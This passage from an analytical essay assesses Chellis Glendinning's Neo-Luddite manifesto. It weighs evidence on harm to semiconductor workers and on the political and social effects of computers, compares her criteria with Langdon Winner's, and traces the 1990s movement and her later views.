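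In *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry* (2017), Kim, Kwon and colleagues made a better comparison, between production workers and office workers in the same industry. Production workers had a significantly higher risk of miscarriage in pregnancies before 2008, but not in those after 2009. The risk seems to have fallen, though perhaps later than we would expect from the removal of one solvent.

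Cancer is harder to study because it is rare among young workers. Public attention in South Korea began with the death from leukemia in 2007 of a 22-year-old woman who had worked in Samsung's chip plants. Other sick workers and bereaved families then went to court. An official study of six chipmakers followed in 2019. Clarke's *Korea's chip industry has exposed women to leukemia risk* reports that women in the industry were 1.19 times as likely as the general population to get leukemia and 1.71 times as likely to die of it. GoodElectronics' *Government admits relatedness of fatalities and illnesses in South Korean semiconductor industry* quotes complaints from SHARPS, a group that campaigns for the workers, that the study left out temporary staff and did not establish a cause. *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers* notes that the investigators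 themselves urged caution, because there were few cases and doctors may have been looking harder for them.

The international evidence is reassuring but weak. Kim, Sung and colleagues (2022), in *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk*, combined studies of workers from the 1960s to 2009 and found that fabrication workers had 1.02 times the leukemia risk of other staff, almost no difference. But seven of the nine studies in the review were of low quality, and few of them separated workers by the tasks they did.

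Lee, Cho and Shin (2023), in *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers*, did separate them, using records for 65,782 people at one company. Of the nearly 20,000 women who operated the machines, eight died of leukemia, compared with 2.7 expected from national rates. No female office workers in the chip division died of it. The excess appeared only among operators who started before 2005. Cleaner factories may explain this, but those who started later had also had less time to fall ill.

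Eight deaths is a small number, and dividing a workforce into enough categories will produce an odd result somewhere by chance. Still, the operators were the obvious group to worry about beforehand. Glendinning's claim that making computers causes disease therefore has a reasonable basis, and her claim that it causes death is plausible. Both harms seem to depend on the period and the job, which weakens the view that making computers must cause them.

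### Using computers

Glendinning also says that using computers causes disease and death. In the 1980s, many office workers feared that screens caused miscarriages, and Sale's chapter in The Anarchist Library lists a coalition on video display terminals among the technology survivors' groups. A year after the manifesto, US government researchers found nearly the same miscarriage rate among telephone operators who worked at screens and those who did not. Long hours of typing do hurt some people's hands and wrists, but these injuries aren't fatal.

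To test Glendinning's charge that computers "enhance centralized political power", researchers have to compare places that got more of a technology with similar places that got less, and see whether rulers became harder to challenge. The results depend on the technology and on who controls it. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition equipment after protests, and that fewer protests followed. But Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries lowered people's approval of their governments, though only where the state did not censor the web. Glendinning's charge seems to hold for states that control the network, but not for all others.

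Loss of "direct experience of life" is a vaguer charge, since a novel also takes its reader away from direct experience. It becomes testable if it means less time with other people or outdoors. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and felt slightly happier, though they also watched more television alone. But when Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman studied a new suburb of Toronto in the late 1990s, they found that residents with fast internet knew more of their neighbors than those without it. One product used in one way can take people away from each other, but Glendinning claims much more than that about computers.

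Interviewers used to finish by asking Glendinning whether she owned a computer. In *interview with a luddite* (Glendinning, 2012), she recalls how much she enjoyed saying no, until a visitor arrived in 2002 with a second-hand Dell laptop. The laptop is not a good argument against her, because she had never denied that computers were useful to their owners.

### Benefits, and the case against whole classes

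The harshest review of *When Technology Wounds*, the Los Angeles Times' *She's Singing the Same Old Song About Technology*, objects that Glendinning counts technology's harms and ignores its benefits. The reviewer points out that people live longer than they used to, and that people in poor countries want the standard of living technology provides. Glendinning doesn't explain how she would feed, clothe and house everyone without modern science. The reviewer argues that thousands may have fallen ill but billions have gained, which "would seem to be a fair trade". Kirkus Reviews was kinder about the interviews but called the book "simplistic in its black/white dichotomies".

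Glendinning wants to dismantle chemical technologies, though not to abolish science. This raises a serious question about food, because fertilizer made from synthetic ammonia helps grow food for nearly half the world's people. She doesn't say how many people farmers could feed without it.

But the reviewer's argument is too hasty, because it adds up the benefits of all technologies together, and the benefits of clean water and vaccines don't justify asbestos. Each technology has to be better than the available alternatives, and the Dalkon Shield was not. "Trade" is also the wrong word when the person who gets cancer isn't the one who gets the computer. The reviewer partly concedes this by remarking that what happens to someone else is "too bad", while what happens to you is a tragedy.

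Glendinning's best reply is that stopping the destruction "requires not just regulating or eliminating individual items like pesticides or nuclear weapons". She thinks that as long as the same outlook produces new items, somebody will always be cleaning up after the last one. The Korean solvent case supports her, because a rule removed one harmful chemical and a company replaced it with another that nobody had tested properly. But a better remedy would be to make companies test chemicals before workers breathe them, which would change the rules for every solvent without eliminating solvents. Regulating a single item can also succeed, as the ban on chlorofluorocarbons did in protecting the ozone layer.

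Harm from some technologies in a class justifies dismantling the whole class only if the harm comes from something they all share, no milder measure would prevent it, and people would be better off with whatever replaced them. Nuclear power comes closest to meeting this test, because every fission reactor produces long-lived waste. Synthetic chemicals have almost nothing in common except that people made them. Computers caused illness through particular factory processes, and their political effects varied with who was in charge.

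Even if the case against a class succeeded, Glendinning doesn't explain what would happen next. She writes only that "we favor the dismantling" of the six, without saying who would do it, which class would go first, how long it would take, or whether governments could force people to comply. The archived *Neo-Luddism* article changes "dismantling" to "destroying", which is not her word, though two of the protests she admires did involve smashing things. Dismantling could equally mean a ban on new products, a slow phase-out by law, or millions of people deciding to give something up.

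These possibilities differ enormously in cost. Sale's best example of successful resistance is the movement against nuclear power, which he credits with slowing the technology, "if not altogether" halting it. He writes that nobody had commissioned a new plant in the United States since 1978. The existing plants kept running, and someone still has to dismantle them. That work takes decades, requires people who understand reactors, and is itself a nuclear technology by Glendinning's broad definition.

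## What did it want built instead, and what came of the program?

The rest of Glendinning's program covers what should replace the six classes of technology she wanted dismantled. Dismantling a power station, for example, creates a need for another source of power.

The second point, in The Anarchist Library's text, sets criteria for new technologies. The people who use a technology should create it, instead of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who profit from mass production and know little about how people use their inventions. Its users and everyone else it affects should be able to understand it. It should be flexible enough not to fix people in one way of living, and it should free them from "technological addiction".

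Her third point lists four kinds of technology:

- community solar, wind and water power
- organic and biological methods in farming, medicine, building, transportation and even defense
- conflict resolution technologies, which emphasize cooperation and lasting relationships
- decentralized social technologies, which encourage people to take part and take responsibility

The last two are technologies only in Glendinning's broad sense, which would include a mediation service or a village assembly. She gives no example of organic defense. She wants organic methods to "derive directly from natural models", but this is a bad test for weapons because it would allow biological weapons such as anthrax.

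In her fourth point, Glendinning calls for a worldview that joins rational thought to creativity, spiritual experience and community, and that treats humans as part of nature. By her argument this should come first, because she thinks a society's worldview determines which technologies it produces. She hopes to "instill" this worldview in Western societies but doesn't say how.

### What Winner wrote

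Glendinning credits Langdon Winner with the idea that users should create their own technologies. Most of her other criteria come from the same few pages of Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in a section near the end called "Luddism as Epistemology".

| Criterion | Winner, 1977 | The Anarchist Library's text, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "begin the search for new technological forms" | "a search for new technological forms" |
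| Makers | Open planning, construction and control to the people who will live with the results | "by the people directly involved in their use" |
| Scale | "immediately intelligible to nonexperts" | "understandable to the people who use them" and to others affected |
| Flexibility | No "permanent, rigid, and irreversible imprint" on people's lives | No "rigid and irreversible imprint" on users |
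| Dependence | The more dependence a technology fosters, the worse it is | "independence from technological addiction" |

Winner and Glendinning differ mainly over who should make technology. Winner would let the public into the planning, which leaves room for engineers, while Glendinning wants users to replace the experts, or at least the experts who make money from mass production. Winner's version is easier to defend, because a village can decide where it needs a bridge but still needs somebody to calculate the load.

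Glendinning writes that Winner "advocates" users creating their own technologies, which is only partly right. Winner introduces his list as what he "could" say if he wanted to "fudge the matter" and finish with some useful-looking proposals. He is convinced that such measures point to a new beginning, but says they have "overtones of utopianism and unreality". He argues that existing technologies occupy the space and use up the resources that new ones would need, and that nobody knows how to design the new ones. Mumford had suggested going back to small-scale crafts, but Winner thinks the world that gave those crafts their meaning has gone, and that reviving them would amount to "decorating the periphery".

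Winner also objects to starting with a new worldview. The counterculture of the late 1960s had tried to change society by "raising one's consciousness". It changed clothes, music and drug use, and managers began to wear bell-bottoms, but the technological structures of everyday life stayed as they were. He argues that people with new ideals have not really begun until they face the question of means. Glendinning says very little about means, though she says a good deal about ideals.

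Winner's own proposal is "epistemological Luddism", taking a technology out of use to learn what it does. A group agrees in advance to give up cars, television or telephones for a time. Its members record what they miss, including anything like an addict's withdrawal symptoms, and then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. A school or factory could also disconnect a crucial part of its system and study the confusion. Winner says he isn't proposing to take a sledgehammer to anything, and he rules out acts that would endanger anyone.

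He is less careful a page or two later, where he suggests that the best experiments would come from refusing to repair systems as they break down. He complains about people propping up freeways, but also centralized water supplies and sewers. If a city let its sewers fail, its residents would learn how much they depended on them, but people would die of the resulting diseases.

In a 2020 interview quoted by Nordmann, Winner proposed a gentler version, disconnecting for "a week, a month or so". Nordmann also reports that Winner had asked students to give up a technology they relied on for one week and write down what happened. Lachney and Dotson's *Epistemological Luddism* (2018) had already tried to revive the idea for present-day conflicts over technology.

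Glendinning wants to dismantle six classes of technology because she thinks she knows what they do. Winner wants to disconnect technologies because he thinks people don't know what the technologies do, and his approach has the great advantage that people can change their minds. Allcott's Facebook experiment was close to what Winner had in mind, and many participants used Facebook less after it ended.

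But a short disconnection mostly reveals habits and dependence. A chip worker would learn nothing from it about her risk of leukemia ten years later, and switching off a reactor for a month doesn't show whether its waste will stay where engineers put it. Winner's method suits Glendinning's complaints about television and computers taking over people's lives much better than it suits her complaints about disease.

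### A village solar installation

A village that runs its own solar power would come about as close as anyone could to the first item on Glendinning's list. Suppose the village has no electricity and buys a few dozen solar panels, some batteries and an inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the alternating current most appliances use. The villagers choose the site, wire their houses and agree on charges at a public meeting.

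The installation does well on flexibility, because the village can add panels, move them or sell them. It has mixed results on understanding, because a villager with some training can find a loose connection or replace a battery, but hardly anyone could repair the inverter's circuit board. The village no longer needs fuel deliveries or a power company, though it does need new batteries every five to fifteen years. Whether the installation promotes political freedom depends on the village, since a family that keeps the key to the battery shed can cut off its neighbors.

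The villagers have assembled their power supply from manufactured parts. To make a typical panel, manufacturers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace, then turn the crude silicon into trichlorosilane, a corrosive and flammable liquid, to purify it. They slice the purified silicon into wafers, etch the wafers with acids and add traces of elements such as phosphorus. The panels therefore depend on chemical technologies, and the inverter, which contains computer chips, depends on computer technologies. Glendinning wants to dismantle both kinds of technology, which would leave the villagers unable to replace the panels or the inverter when they broke.

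Glendinning could reply that people may use the old industries while they build new ones. Sale, in the chapter at The Anarchist Library, says that many Neo-Luddites accept telephones, faxes and jet planes on these terms, as a compromise that "sits easily with no one". A solar panel can last thirty years, but she would still have to explain how people would then replace it.

Glendinning's better reply is that she asked for solar technologies and never mentioned silicon. People can heat water in black pipes behind glass, dry crops in the sun and build houses that face south. Windmills can pump water, and streams can turn mills. A local metalworker could build and mend most of this equipment, so it meets her criteria better than solar panels do.

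This makes the program consistent, but sun-warmed pipes can't run a refrigerator for vaccines or give a child light to read by. A water turbine could do both if there is a good stream nearby, though its generator might count among the electromagnetic technologies on Glendinning's list. She also says that users should shape their technologies. If the villagers consider both options and choose the panels, she has to either reject their choice or give up part of her list.

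### The movement of the 1990s

In 1993, a group of technology critics met in San Francisco. According to Sale's chapter, the Foundation for Deep Ecology brought the group together, and its coordinators were Helena Norberg-Hodge, who worked to preserve the traditional culture of Ladakh in the Himalayas, and Jerry Mander. Glendinning recalls that Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and essayist, bellowed "I am a Luddite!" and that everyone burst out laughing. She writes that until then they had mostly worked alone and treated the word as taboo.

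Most of the later work Glendinning attributes to the group was opposition. Some members fought the search for commercially useful organisms in Yellowstone National Park, and others investigated the harm computers might do in schools. The biologist Martha Crouch quit her university in protest at its work with biotechnology companies. Glendinning lists inventors of alternative technology among the "other thinkers and activists" working at the same time, so the people best placed to carry out the second and third points of her program were mostly outside the group.

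Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) brought the manifesto to many more readers but also changed it. His summary of the first principle leaves out the statement that Neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology" and the test of whether a technology destroys lives and communities. It keeps only the objection to technologies that come from the wrong worldview, which is the weaker half of the principle. Sale does report that Glendinning wanted new technologies, but a reader who knew only his summary of the three principles would think her more hostile to technology than she was.

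Bauerlein (1996), in *The Luddites are Back*, describes Sale, a historian, taking a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at an *Utne Reader* forum in January 1995. In a New York performance with Glendinning and Stephanie Mills, Sale played a Luddite from 1811 who also smashes a computer. Glendinning played a modern writer upset that publishers now insist she submit her work from a computer. The writer's problem is more interesting than the smashing, because breaking computers would not change what her publisher requires.

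The movement owed much of its publicity to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. In September 1995, the *Washington Post* printed his 35,000-word attack on industrial society, sharing the cost with the *New York Times*, after he offered to stop killing if they published it. Interview requests for the Neo-Luddites then came "at a gallop", as Glendinning puts it, and Sale's book got more attention than it otherwise would have. Sale called the Unabomber's essay badly written but said they shared "a great many views".

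Bauerlein remarks that Kaczynski could have taken some of his points from Sale or others, including Glendinning, but this shows only that some of their points are similar. Kaczynski had been sending bombs for twelve years when Glendinning published the manifesto, and nothing in her program calls for hurting anyone.

The police arrested Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on April 3, 1996, ten days before the Second Luddite Congress opened at a Quaker meetinghouse in Barnesville, Ohio. In *Questioning Progress*, his account as a delegate, Basney credits Glendinning's manifesto with formally reviving the word "Luddite". He says the original Luddites, unlike the Unabomber, distinguished carefully between machines and people. They usually did, although in 1812 some of them shot and killed the mill owner William Horsfall.

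About 250 delegates came, including farmers, lawyers and an employee of an engineering firm who introduced himself as "one of the enemy". Glenn (1996), in *Beardless in Barnesville*, reports that they spent the first day quarreling. Delegates asked Sale which machines he had used to write his books, political activists mocked people who preferred to do things for themselves, and city dwellers scoffed at farmers. The next day Scott Savage, the Quaker editor of *Plain* magazine, had them sit together for two hours, mostly in silence, speaking only when moved to. Afterward many dropped their grievances and made practical suggestions. One man applied Glendinning's third principle by proposing that before buying anything, people should call the manufacturer and ask about its workers' conditions and its use of natural resources.

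A Quaker meeting, which needs no factory, is a good example of what Glendinning meant by conflict resolution and decentralized social technologies. It worked here among people who already agreed on a great deal and had traveled far to meet, and who then approved a "Statement of Means". In the lines Glenn quotes, they called for times of rest and "times of fasting from production and consumption", which is closer to Winner's temporary disconnection than to Glendinning's dismantling.

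The congress also heard some evidence that people can live well with less. The writer Bill McKibben described Kerala, a state in southern India where income averaged about $330 a year but life expectancy was close to that of the United States and nearly everyone could read. Basney takes this to show that communities can make social progress without the elaborate technologies of rich countries. Kerala shows that schools, land reform and basic health care can do a great deal for poor people. But like the village with its panels, it got more from industrial society than the story suggests. Its clinics used vaccines and antibiotics, and many families lived partly on money from relatives working in the oil states of the Persian Gulf.

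Basney himself thinks the local community should choose technologies, because its members can weigh family, work and land together. He admits that such communities are disappearing fast. They also can't settle everything locally, since a town that bans a pesticide still gets it in the river from the farms upstream.

### Glendinning's later views

In 2009, Mills, Glendinning and Sale looked back on the movement in an email conversation that CounterPunch published. Glendinning said companies persuaded people that they could not survive without a gadget they couldn't have imagined a year earlier. She said the older equipment then became hard to find or illegal, until people depended on the new technology so much that it was "impossible to protest". She still thought the original Luddites "had it down".

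The three friends did not agree on how much to give up. Mills thought people must accept pain and short lives as part of living within nature. Glendinning replied that history is full of peoples who lived "gracious and long lives". Studies of modern hunter-gatherers support her about adults, who often reach their sixties or seventies, but about four in ten children die before fifteen. Sale went furthest and called technology "essentially antagonistic to nature", which helps explain why he had left "not anti-technology" out of his summary. He predicted catastrophes within ten or twenty years, and had already bet Kevin Kelly of *Wired* $1,000 that technology would wreck the world by 2020. The judge of the bet ruled for Kelly, and Sale refused to accept the decision.

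By the time Glendinning wrote her online book for the Luddite bicentenary, she thought the movement was over. It had risen like a star, she writes, "only to burn away". Most members had got a computer and a cell phone. Some had won grants for more manageable work, and more than one had said that, for strategic reasons, the group should stop talking about technology. She blames the group's failure to imagine what was coming.

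Her 2009 account of dependence explains more. A writer could easily refuse a computer in 1990, but refusing became harder every year as publishers, banks and friends went online. Even people who had foreseen this would have found it hard to hold out alone. For much the same reason, Winner's experiment needed a group whose members had agreed in advance. Savage moved his telephone out to the barn the day after the congress, but he lived among other Quakers who were trying to live plainly.

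The online book also includes a revised manifesto, and several of the changes are improvements. In 1990, harm and origin were separate grounds for rejecting a technology. In 2012, Glendinning opposes technologies that "are destructive and that emanate from" a worldview she rejects. Read literally, this requires both grounds, so solar cells could no longer be rejected for their origin alone, though she may only have been shortening the sentence. She now asks who gains from a technology as well as who loses. She also says computers cause disease and death in their manufacture, where the original said "in their manufacture and use". That fits the evidence better, although she still blames non-ionizing radiation for disease, an objection that would apply to using a laptop with Wi-Fi.

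Other changes weaken the program. Glendinning removed conflict resolution from the list of favored technologies, along with the credit to Winner. New technologies now have to be understandable only to the people who use them, which leaves out the neighbors of a factory. She also cut the criterion about technological addiction, which is odd because another chapter of the same book reprints her 1993 argument that the whole society is addicted to technology. She doesn't explain these changes. The revised text ends with the date "(1990)", and only a note identifies it as her adaptation, so readers can easily mistake the new wording for the old.

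In June 2024, the writer Richard Heinberg interviewed Glendinning for Resilience's *The Addiction Afflicting Billions*. She had become a citizen of Bolivia. She says that nobody she knew there had a car or a cell phone when she first arrived in 2006, and that everyone now "walks around staring at screens". She still thinks of modern society's dependence on technology as an addiction, but says that taking part is often necessary for survival.

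Glendinning told Heinberg that she no longer thinks much about hope and looks for meaning in small acts that restore a sense of community. As an example, she described a Saturday decades earlier on a shopping street in San Francisco, when a pile of debris had stopped a car and the drivers behind it were honking. Everyone on the sidewalk stood and watched, so she walked into the road and cleared the debris.
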